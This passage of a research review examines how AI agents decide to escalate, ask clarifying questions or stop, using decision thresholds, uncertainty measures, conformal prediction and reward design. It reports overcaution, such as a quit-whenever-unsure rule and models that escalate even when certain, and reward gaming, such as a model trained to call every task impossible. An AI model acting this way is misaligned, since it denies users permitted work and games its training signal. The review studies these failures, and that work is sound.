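Shaikh studies a decision that does respond to new evidence. A small "junior" model writes an answer and can hand the question to a larger "senior" model at any point, so escalation here means going to a stronger model. After each token, software updates b, the estimated probability that the junior's finished answer will be right, using signals such as the model's uncertainty about its next token. Let κ be the cost of each further token, γ the cost of escalating, L the cost of an error and q the senior's accuracy. If the junior could only escalate now or finish alone, it should escalate after t of its T tokens when

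b < q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L.

The first two terms are the threshold for asking a fallible person. The last term adds the cost of the tokens the junior would still have to write.

Shaikh tested this in a simulation with 40 tokens at 0.002 each, an escalation cost of 0.15, an error cost of 1 and a senior that is right 90% of the time. The threshold starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.75. Since the junior begins with a 60% chance of success, this rule escalates 62% of questions after a single token. The rule doesn't account for the option of reading one more signal before deciding. Thresholds calculated backwards from the last token do, and they stay between 0.02 and 0.08 until the final token, where the threshold jumps to 0.75. They are so low because another token costs so little that the junior should wait unless it is almost certain to fail.

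| Rule in the simulation | Correct | Computing cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always escalate | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Escalate now or finish alone | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Thresholds found by working backwards | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The changing threshold required no tuning, but it was only 0.2 percentage points better than a well-chosen constant one. Shaikh points out that the mixture beats the senior model only because the simulated senior is equally reliable on easy and hard questions.

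The best threshold for escalating can both fall and rise. When Shaikh made tokens ten times as expensive, the threshold stayed near 1 for the first 20 tokens, fell to about 0.20 near the 37th and rose to 0.30 by the 39th. Escalating early saves the cost of the remaining tokens, while waiting provides more evidence, and the balance between the two shifts during the run. Shaikh retracts an earlier draft's claim that the thresholds always rise, and gives a counterexample.

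Shaikh is an independent researcher working alone, so the conditions of his proofs deserve a close look. The proof that a threshold is the best form of rule appears sound under its assumptions. It assumes that the signals are independent and identically distributed among answers that will turn out right, and likewise among those that will turn out wrong, and that the senior is equally reliable on every question. The junior can't give up or answer early, so the model covers only part of the agent's choice.

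Real text breaks the first condition, since uncertainty at one token is related to uncertainty at the next. Breaking the second may do more damage, because both models tend to fail on hard questions. If the junior has a 5% chance of success and the senior 10%, escalating raises the chance by 0.05 at a cost of 0.15. The best rule may then be to escalate at middling confidence but not at the lowest, which can't be done with a single threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an agent needs to know whether acting differently now would change the outcome, and a high risk of failure doesn't show that it would.

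Shaikh's one test with real models used 257 short Python tasks. A Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of them, and one with 7 billion solved 80.9%. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed. With a constant threshold of 50%, the smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated 2% fewer tokens than the smaller model did alone. Deciding whether to escalate only after the smaller model had finished gave about the same success rate, but took 41% more tokens than the smaller model alone.

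These savings are smaller in money than in tokens, because the tokens that early escalation saves come from the smaller, cheaper model. Shaikh counts a token from either model as one unit, although the larger model has almost five times as many parameters. The test also didn't use the changing threshold, so the evidence for that threshold comes entirely from simulation.

Shaikh's main practical conclusion is that accurate confidence matters more than an elaborate rule. He proves that, for a single choice between escalating and finishing alone at the break-even threshold, errors in b add at most L times their average size to the expected cost. If b is off by ten percentage points on average and an error costs $50, the extra cost is at most $5. This bound doesn't cover a whole run with changing thresholds or compare better confidence estimates with better rules. The simulation supports the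 conclusion more directly. When 30% of the failing answers produced the same signals as good ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior's escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%.

### Actions that cannot be undone

If someone can reverse an error, the agent can sometimes act first and let the user correct it. Suppose the user notices a wrong payment 90% of the time and can cancel it for $2, and that an unnoticed one costs $50. An error then costs

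0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = $6.80

on average, and with a $5 question the agent should act alone above 26% confidence. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* builds this into its calculation by estimating the value of acting, receiving a correction and acting again. If nobody can recall the payment, the threshold goes back to 90%, and the agent has to ask before it pays.

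A simpler precaution is to tell the agent to stop whenever it sees a risk. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios that combined vague instructions with risky tools, such as bank transfers and door locks. Telling the agent only that it could quit raised average safety by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Giving it a list of situations in which it had to quit raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks when given that list. Its helpfulness score barely changed, but the score had little room to fall because it started at only 1.05 out of 3.

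The list required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, however small or easy to repair. That amounts to a threshold near 100% for every action. This rule did well in scenarios the researchers had chosen because they were dangerous, but it would probably stop the agent far too often on ordinary work.

When errors are irreversible, a separate risk threshold for each action can also be too lenient, because the risks accumulate. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster per action has a 1 − 0.999^1000 = 63% chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore judge an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, which is the product of its chances in each round. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows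 what they would do.

The first result is that, in the worst case, catastrophe becomes almost certain if the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action. The agent learns nothing about one region by asking in another, and it never asks in most of them.

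Their second result guarantees that, under certain conditions, the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks. The mentor must be available in every round, before the agent acts. What the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, and the agent must be able to measure how similar two situations are. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from a stream of examples. This means the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the situations must not be too concentrated in a few places. Both dimensions measure how complicated the patterns in a class can be.

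The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers and usually follows it. It asks the mentor when the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. Because unfamiliarity triggers the question, the agent asks even when it is confidently wrong in a new kind of situation. A careless mentor weakens the guarantee, since the agent is only about as safe as the mentor.

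Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that also have to do useful work, in a world where each action affects what comes next and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. Again the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and its questions become rarer. But they become rarer very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper limit on questions over T rounds grows in proportion to

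T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

Leaving out constant factors, a million rounds allow about 32,000 questions when n is 1, 534,000 when n is 10 and 934,000 when n is 100. A useful description of an office agent's situation would probably need far more than 100 numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting from existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. However, the agent would still need a perfect measure of similarity, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

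## Can an agent tell that it is uncertain or stuck?

The rules for stopping and asking assume that the agent's chance of success is known. In practice, the agent or the software around it has to estimate that chance and, when it is low, find out why, because the reason determines what the agent should do next.

### Three reasons for doubt

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a supplier's March invoice, and the agent is only 50% confident of getting it right. It may lack a fact, such as the supplier's new account number, which it can look up for a few cents. The supplier may have sent two invoices in March, in which case the agent has to ask the user which one to pay, because it can't find that out by searching. Or the payment may take more calls than the agent has left, so it should stop or hand over the task.

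Lin and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a single confidence score can't distinguish these cases. Their survey sorts 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of the agent's work. Besides missing knowledge and ambiguity, they list three sources that matter more for agents than for models that answer once. Tools can return wrong or outdated results, which calls for checking a second source of information. Early errors can spread to later steps, which calls for going back and replanning. Several agents can also agree because they share a mistake.

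Statisticians call noise or ambiguity in the task aleatoric uncertainty, and missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty. In theory, comparing several models separates the two:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models.

Suppose two models have to choose between the two March invoices. If each gives both invoices 50%, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model is certain of the first invoice and the other is certain of the second, the uncertainty is epistemic. The average prediction is 50% in both cases. But a company usually runs only one model, so the disagreement term is zero and the formula counts the model's ignorance as ambiguity. Lin and colleagues partly address this by having the model answer several clarified versions of the request. If the answers differ mainly between versions, the request is probably ambiguous. If they vary even within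 one version, the model probably lacks knowledge.

### What each signal costs

| Signal | How the software obtains it | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | It reads how likely the model was to write each token | Almost none, if the provider reveals them | Different wordings of one answer divide the probability between them |
| Stated confidence | The prompt asks for a percentage | About one line of text per turn | Models often overstate it |
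| Repeated samples | The model answers several times, and the software measures disagreement | Five samples at each of 20 turns take 100 generations | A model can make the same mistake every time |
| Internal activations | A small classifier reads the model's internal state | Little per turn, after training on labelled examples | It needs access to the model's internals, and researchers have rarely tested it on agents' actions |
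| Signs in the trajectory | The software counts turns, errors and repeated calls | Almost none | They appear only after the agent has wasted some effort |

When an agent samples several answers to measure its uncertainty, it can group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. Grouping actions is harder, because two commands that look almost alike can have very different effects. Sampling whole runs may also be impossible, since an agent that repeats a run five times may send the same email five times.

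Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, compared 15 measures of uncertainty on the same actions. They had the open model Qwen3-80B attempt 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and had GPT-5.2 label each of the 2,411 steps as useful or not. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen step labelled not useful gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen useful one, where guessing would give 50%.

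Three measures based on the token probabilities of the action scored 68% to 71%. The twelve that used repeated samples scored 55% to 67%, although they needed much more computation. One likely reason is that the agent had to pick its action from a list of allowed commands, so differences in wording hardly mattered. The three token measures scored 60% to 68% when Piatrashyn and colleagues applied them to the model's reasoning instead.

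GPT-5.2, which labeled the steps, was instructed to count pointless repetition as a bad step. These scores may therefore partly reflect how well the measures detect that an agent is stuck, as well as that it is about to make a mistake.

### Confident steps in a failing run

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent has a 97% chance of getting each one right. If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

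0.97^20 ≈ 54%.

If an agent has an independent 97% chance of getting each step right, and any error makes the task fail, it will fail almost half of its 20-step tasks. Even if it estimates those chances accurately, it will never ask for help if it asks only when its confidence in a step falls below 90%. Over 50 steps, its chance of completing the task falls to 22%.

An average success rate of 97% per step over 20 steps is compatible with very different success rates for whole runs, depending on how the failures are distributed. If all the failures occur in the same runs, perhaps because a misread instruction spoils every step, 97% of runs succeed. If no run contains more than one failure, then 20 × 3% = 60% of runs contain one, and only 40% succeed. When steps aren't independent, multiplying the per-step rates gives the exact success rate for whole runs only if each 97% is the chance of success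 given that all earlier steps succeeded. The multiplication also assumes that the agent can't repair a mistake, although real agents often retry.

Lin and colleagues measured this effect on ALFWorld, where a built-in planner shows whether a step has taken the agent further from its goal. Through step 20, 62% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs were free of such errors, compared with the 49% expected from multiplying the average success rates of its steps. The actual share was higher because errors clustered in the same runs. Through step 50, 27% of runs were free of these errors, compared with an expected 14%.

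Multiplying per-step confidence can also greatly overestimate an agent's chance of success if the agent is overconfident. If an agent reports 97% confidence per step but succeeds 93% of the time, its estimated chance of completing 20 independent steps is 54%, while its true chance is 23%. In a separate experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence was off by 16 to 20 percentage points per question and by 36 to 53 for the whole chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence on individual questions contributed about ten times as much to the final error as the correlation did.

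Agents can recover from an error and still fail the task. Among ALFWorld runs with an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models rated their confidence in that step at about 85% on average. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps used to undo the error. Harder tasks probably also produce more errors, so the errors may not account for all of the failures.

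### Which measures predicted failure?

Longer agent runs tend to fail more often, so any signal that changes with length can seem to predict failure. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the agent's own estimates with a baseline that used only the current step number. At each step, the agent stated its confidence in the action and estimated the chance that the whole task would succeed. The table gives the AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones.

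| Tasks and model | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA search questions, Qwen2.5-32B | 59.1% | 63.0% | 56.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 53.3% | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 66.2% | 76.8% |

On HotpotQA, where the agent had at most six steps, the product of step confidences predicted success better than the step number did. On ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps, counting steps worked far better than asking the agent for its chance of success. Successful runs there usually finished early, so an agent still working at step 40 would probably fail. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing because it tended to state higher chances of success in the runs that failed.

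Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both of its confidence signals ranked runs better than the step number did. But the model's estimates of its chance of success were too high by about 25 percentage points early in its runs, and by more later.

All the models became more overconfident about the final outcome as their runs went on. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B understated its chance of success by 12 points over the first ten steps and overstated it by 42 points over the last ten. Averaging over the whole run hides much of this because the early and late errors partly cancel. The late errors matter more to someone deciding whether to stop the agent.

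A developer can use the results of past runs to correct an agent's stated confidence. If tasks succeed 55% of the time when the agent says 80%, the software replaces 80% with 55%. On HotpotQA this reduced the average calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points, and 25 labelled runs were enough to improve on the raw estimates in about three quarters of trials. But the correction left the late overconfidence almost unchanged and didn't help separate good runs from bad ones. For Llama on ALFWorld, it in effect replaced every forecast with the average, 11%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a developer decide which run to stop.

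These experiments tested stated confidence and simple calculations based on it, but not repeated samples or internal activations, and the long tasks used only two fairly small models. The results still give developers a reason to check that a more elaborate measure beats a step counter.

### Passing uncertain actions to a larger model

Piatrashyn and colleagues used their token measures to decide, at each step, whether a small model should act or pass the choice to a larger one. The small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action of L tokens. The software then calculates

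u = −(1/L) × Σ log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, u is 0.34. If u exceeds a threshold, the larger model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the proposal. Piatrashyn and colleagues call this measure perplexity, although perplexity usually means the exponential of this quantity. The choice makes no difference to which actions exceed a threshold.

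Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on 100 practice episodes the small model played alone, so that an average of five actions per episode would exceed it. This controls how often the system uses the larger model, not how many errors it makes. In the test, Qwen3-80B handed only about 3.6 actions per episode to GPT-5.2. Some discrepancy was to be expected, because the larger model's actions change the situations the small model meets next. They suggest adjusting the threshold in practice runs where the larger model is already helping.

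The table gives the results for 400 ALFWorld tasks.

| Who chooses the actions | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, passing random actions to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, passing uncertain actions to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | about $45 |

The combination matched GPT-5.2's success rate for a little over a third of the cost, with about 15% as many calls to GPT-5.2. But passing actions to GPT-5.2 at random produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained. Using perplexity to choose which actions to pass added the other 3.8 points, which could be chance given the reported uncertainty, although perplexity also beat random choice when Qwen3-80B was paired with a larger Qwen model.

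A small model with help from a larger one didn't always match the larger model alone. On MiniGrid, a navigation game, Qwen3-80B with help from GPT-5.2 solved 95.0% of tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 99.0%. The saving also depends on the small model's price. With Llama 3.3-70B as the small model, the ALFWorld tasks cost $29.24 without help and $30.76 with it. The latter is only about a third less than the cost of using GPT-5.2 throughout.

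On ALFWorld, many of the calls for help came late because the small model became more uncertain as a failing run went on. By then, the larger model, GPT-5.2, had to read a long history. This explains why passing it uncertain actions cost more than passing it random ones, even though it received slightly fewer uncertain actions.

### Forecasting the remaining work

An agent can be sure of its next action and still have too little budget to finish. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recognise this. They recorded five models working on Sokoban puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse business, then replayed each run one turn at a time. At every turn, the same model had to give a lower and an upper bound on the resources it still needed, or declare the task impossible within the budget. Most budgets were in tokens, but the warehouse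 had limits on money, time and storage.

A forecast earned points only if it contained the true amount R, and then it earned

1 − (width of the interval / R),

or zero if the interval was wider than R. If the agent still needed 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,100 earned 0.8, and one of 500 to 1,500 earned nothing.

The forecasts were poor. In successful runs, no model's intervals contained the true amount more than 50.2% of the time on any task, and some models did far worse. For all 20 combinations of model and task, forecasts were too low more often than too high. Models that solved more tasks weren't reliably better at forecasting. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the software repairs, and its intervals contained the true amount 30.3% of the time, while GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8% and its intervals contained the true amount 44.3% of the time.

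The models also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They changed their forecasts sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even late warnings can save tokens. Lin, Wang and colleagues calculated that automatically stopping each run at the first forecast of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The table shows the results by task. A false alarm is a forecast of "impossible" in a run that would have succeeded.

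| Task | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms, as a share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| Software repairs | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

The share of forecasts that were false alarms understates the share of runs wrongly abandoned, because a single false alarm can stop a run. GPT-5.2 raised 176 false alarms in the warehouse, and each run had ten forecasts, so the alarms came from at least 18 of the 64 runs that could have succeeded. Stopping at the first alarm would have abandoned more than a quarter of those 64 runs. The average loss of 1.6 to 4.2 points does not reflect this, because almost all the false alarms came from the warehouse.

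The savings also don't account for the cost of the forecasts. A company that asks for a forecast every turn pays for forecasts in successful runs too, and the model must process the history again for each one. Asking every few turns, or only after half the budget is spent, would cost less.

Training improved some of these skills more than others. Lin, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban forecasts, half for runs that could succeed and half for runs that couldn't. After it imitated correct answers, its accuracy in telling the two apart rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Guessing would score 50%, so much of this gain probably came from learning to answer in the required format. The share of its intervals that contained the true amount rose from 10.5% to 46.8% after imitation and reinforcement learning. Much wider intervals raised that share above 90% but were too vague for planning.

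Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage failed because the model learned to call every task impossible, which earned a small, certain reward on half of the examples. Skills learned on one task also carried over poorly. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested trained models on a different task, where the models earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original one.

### Setting a threshold from past tasks

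Turning a confidence score into a decision requires a threshold. Developers usually choose one by running the agent on held-out tasks with known outcomes, calculating how many errors and unnecessary questions each threshold would produce, and picking the one with the best balance. They should then test it on a second set of tasks, because the threshold that looks best on one set does so partly by luck.

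The number of runs matters more than the number of forecasts in them. Claude Opus 4.7 raised no false alarms in 512 software-repair forecasts, but these came from at most 46 successful runs. If none of 46 independent runs has a false alarm, the true rate of runs with false alarms could still be as high as 6%.

Conformal methods set a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Suppose a developer has 99 past decisions with known correct actions, and wants the agent's shortlist to include the correct action at least 90% of the time. For each past decision, the software records 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct action. It then takes the 90th smallest of these 99 scores, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.7, the shortlist for a new decision contains every action with a probability of at least 0.3.

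The agent acts if exactly one action is on the shortlist, and asks otherwise. For example, it acts when the probabilities of three actions are 85%, 10% and 5%, but asks when they are 55%, 35% and 10%, because two actions remain on the shortlist. Piatrashyn and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues (2023), who used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person. Piatrashyn and colleagues note that the method requires a score for every possible action, which can take a lot of computation when there are many.

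The guarantee holds because a new decision's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the old ones, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. The guarantee applies to all decisions taken together, but not separately to those where the agent acts alone. If the agent acts alone in 20% of cases, half of those actions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

The 90% guarantee applies to each decision, not to a whole run. To get a guarantee for whole runs, the developer can treat each practice run as one case and record its highest score. This requires knowing which actions are correct at every step of the practice runs, and it usually loosens the threshold for the shortlist, so the agent asks more often.

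The method requires the new case and the old ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order makes no difference. It doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Lin and colleagues point out that the steps of a single run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on what happened before, and they list guarantees for whole runs among the field's open problems. Whole tasks come closer to meeting the condition, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. If a company sets its threshold on routine invoices and then gives the agent contract disputes, the 90% no longer applies, and the company can't detect this from the calculation. A new model, a changed tool or a different group of customers can have the same effect, so the company has to collect new cases and set the threshold again.

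## Can agents be trained to escalate?

A company can keep the threshold outside the model, in software that compares a confidence score with a set number to decide whether to call a person. Training could instead teach the model to make this decision itself, by weighing its chance of being right against the cost of an error and the cost of asking a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well language models do this before and after training.

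### When the agent knows the odds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used large sets of recorded cases to test whether models could predict if a hotel guest would keep a booking, if a lender would approve a loan, if crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose either to implement it or to escalate to a person. Escalating carried a penalty for the person's labour, implementing a wrong prediction carried a larger one, and implementing a correct prediction carried none. The prompts gave only the ratio of the two penalties. If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for escalating, the model should implement a prediction only when its chance of being correct is above 1 − 1/4 = 75%.

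Most prompts also contained a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Because the hint indicated how likely the language model's prediction was to be right, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could study the threshold separately from the language model's own estimate of its accuracy.

Eight models first received the hint without any costs. A line fitted to each model's escalation rates gives the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The last column of the table converts this threshold into the cost ratio that would justify it.

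| Model | Escalates half the time at an accuracy of | Cost of an error, in escalations, that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

The last two models would escalate more than half the time even if the hint gave an accuracy of 100%. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompt stated no costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that accepts many more errors. It couldn't have predicted this from the models' sizes, because the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

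DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 too high on toxic comments. This method assumes that a model keeps the same escalation threshold without the hint, which may not be true.

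Next they restored the hint and tried to move two of the models towards the best rule for a cost ratio of four. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between implementing and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

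Qwen3.5-9B made little use of the cost ratio unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning without the cost ratio improved its predictions but made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Qwen3.5-9B learned to imitate worked answers that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeds 1. For example, if the hint gives an accuracy of 91% and the cost ratio is 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should implement its decision. If the ratio is 20, the result is 1.8, so the model should escalate. Training covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, with six ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the right choice in at least 98.3% of cases on each of these tasks, regardless of how the prompt described the costs. It also made the right choice every time on the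 film task, which was not in its training.

But the film prompts contained the same kind of hint, so the model only had to read a number and do the same multiplication. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint from the hotel and loan prompts, the model followed the same steps with an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it to apply the rule, but not to estimate its own chance of success. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time, mainly because the exact accuracy hardly matters when the cost ratio is very high or very low. At a ratio of four, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

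### What a question should cost in training

Imitation needs examples of good decisions. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different choices, and the good ones must earn more reward. Suppose a correct action earns 1, an error −1 and stopping 0. Asking a question carries a penalty of q and always leads to the correct action, so it earns 1 − q. If the agent acts without asking and has a probability p of being right, it earns 2p − 1 on average. The table shows its best choice at three levels of confidence.

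| Price of a question | Reward for asking | At 95% | At 70% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Act | Ask | Ask |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Act | Act | Ask |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Act | Act | Stop |

When asking carries no penalty, it beats acting at any confidence below 100%, so the agent learns to hand over everything. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, it should act alone when its confidence is above 90%. With a penalty of 1.5, it should never ask, and should guess whenever its confidence is above 50%. At 30% it should still stop, because wrong answers are also penalized. Under simpler rewards that give 0 for both a wrong answer and a stop, an agent that is penalized too heavily for asking does best to guess even at 1% confidence.

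A penalty on tool calls changes these choices. Suppose each call reduces the reward by 0.05, questions carry no penalty, and the agent is certain to finish a task with ten more calls. Doing the work earns 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, while handing the task to a person at once earns 1. The agent learns to hand over work it could have done. A hand-over penalty of 0.2 isn't enough to prevent this, since 0.8 still beats 0.5. The penalty has to account for the work the person takes over as well as the interruption.

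The opposite mistake is to penalize questions but not tool calls. Suppose completing a task earns a reward of 1, asking a question carries a penalty of 0.3, and each search has a 1% chance of finding the missing fact. An agent that asks at once gets 0.70. If it first makes up to forty searches, it has a 33% chance of avoiding the question and gets 0.80 on average, so it makes about 33 searches to gain 0.10. If the real cost of each call is equivalent to 0.05, those searches cost 1.65, more than the task is worth.

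A high penalty for asking questions can also make an agent stop asking early in training, and it may never start again, for the same reason as in call-count collapse. A designer could guard against this by requiring some attempts to include a question, much as Chen and colleagues required some attempts without tools.

### Which questions does the reward teach?

In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a small controller learns when a working model should consult a stronger one. Training changes only the controller. The price of a consultation is

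0.10 × (average cost of a consultation / average cost of consulting at every opportunity).

If a run offers eight equally expensive opportunities to consult, the penalty is 0.0125 for each consultation and 0.10 for using all eight. This keeps the total penalty comparable between tasks with many opportunities and those with few. The researchers used runs they had already recorded to recalculate the controller's choices under other penalties. Those runs contain little information about situations that would arise only if the controller consulted much more or much less often.

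A fixed penalty per question makes an agent ask fewer questions, but doesn't identify the bad ones. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies dialogues in which it is unclear what a speaker is referring to. Training gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a successful attempt reinforces redundant questions along with useful ones.

A reward for each turn can separate the two more directly. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), an agent chooses at every turn whether to think, ask or answer, and earns a reward for how informative the turn was. A simulated user who knows the intended question replies to the agent. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* similarly rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, rather than questions that only sound fluent or polite. Either reward could still encourage a question whose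 answer is informative but doesn't change what the agent does next, so asking still needs a penalty.

An agent can also abstain instead of answering or asking. Lin and colleagues cite Baidya (2026) and Zhao and colleagues (2026) as examples of work that uses fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to train a model to choose among all three. They also describe a method by Pan and colleagues (2026) that gives the agent positive credit for abstaining in a run that would have failed and negative credit for abstaining in one that would have succeeded. The method counters the incentive to give up quickly that a plain cost penalty creates on hard tasks, but it requires a good estimate of what would have happened if the agent had continued.

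An older approach, refusal tuning, avoids that estimate. According to Lin and colleagues, it trains the model to add "sure" to its answers on training questions it already gets right and "unsure" on the rest. The labels describe the model as it was before training, so they can go out of date as it learns.

A model may detect that a question lacks information and still go on reasoning, so the length of a refusal matters too. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) adds a length term to encourage the model to stop earlier on unanswerable questions. The term is zero whenever the model correctly answers an answerable question or correctly abstains, so it can't disturb behaviour that already works. This is the reverse of *FrogNano*'s penalty, which targets long solutions rather than long reasoning on unanswerable questions.

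Counting an agent's questions isn't a good way to judge any of these methods. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined. Other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but differed substantially in how often they made the correct decision across both kinds.

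### Noticing that something is missing

In many of these experiments, the request is ambiguous from the start, but an agent at work often discovers the ambiguity halfway through a task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 database and software tasks. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask for the missing information, but it has to find out what is missing. The table shows the results for the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

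| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask for missing information. The two GPT models mostly failed to ask, while Gemini asked about more gaps but wasted more questions. Asking everything at the start wouldn't have helped much. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but about 11% when it saw only the task description.

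Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into a score called Ask-F1. If P is the share of questions that were relevant and R is the share of gaps the agent asked about, the score is

2PR / (P + R).

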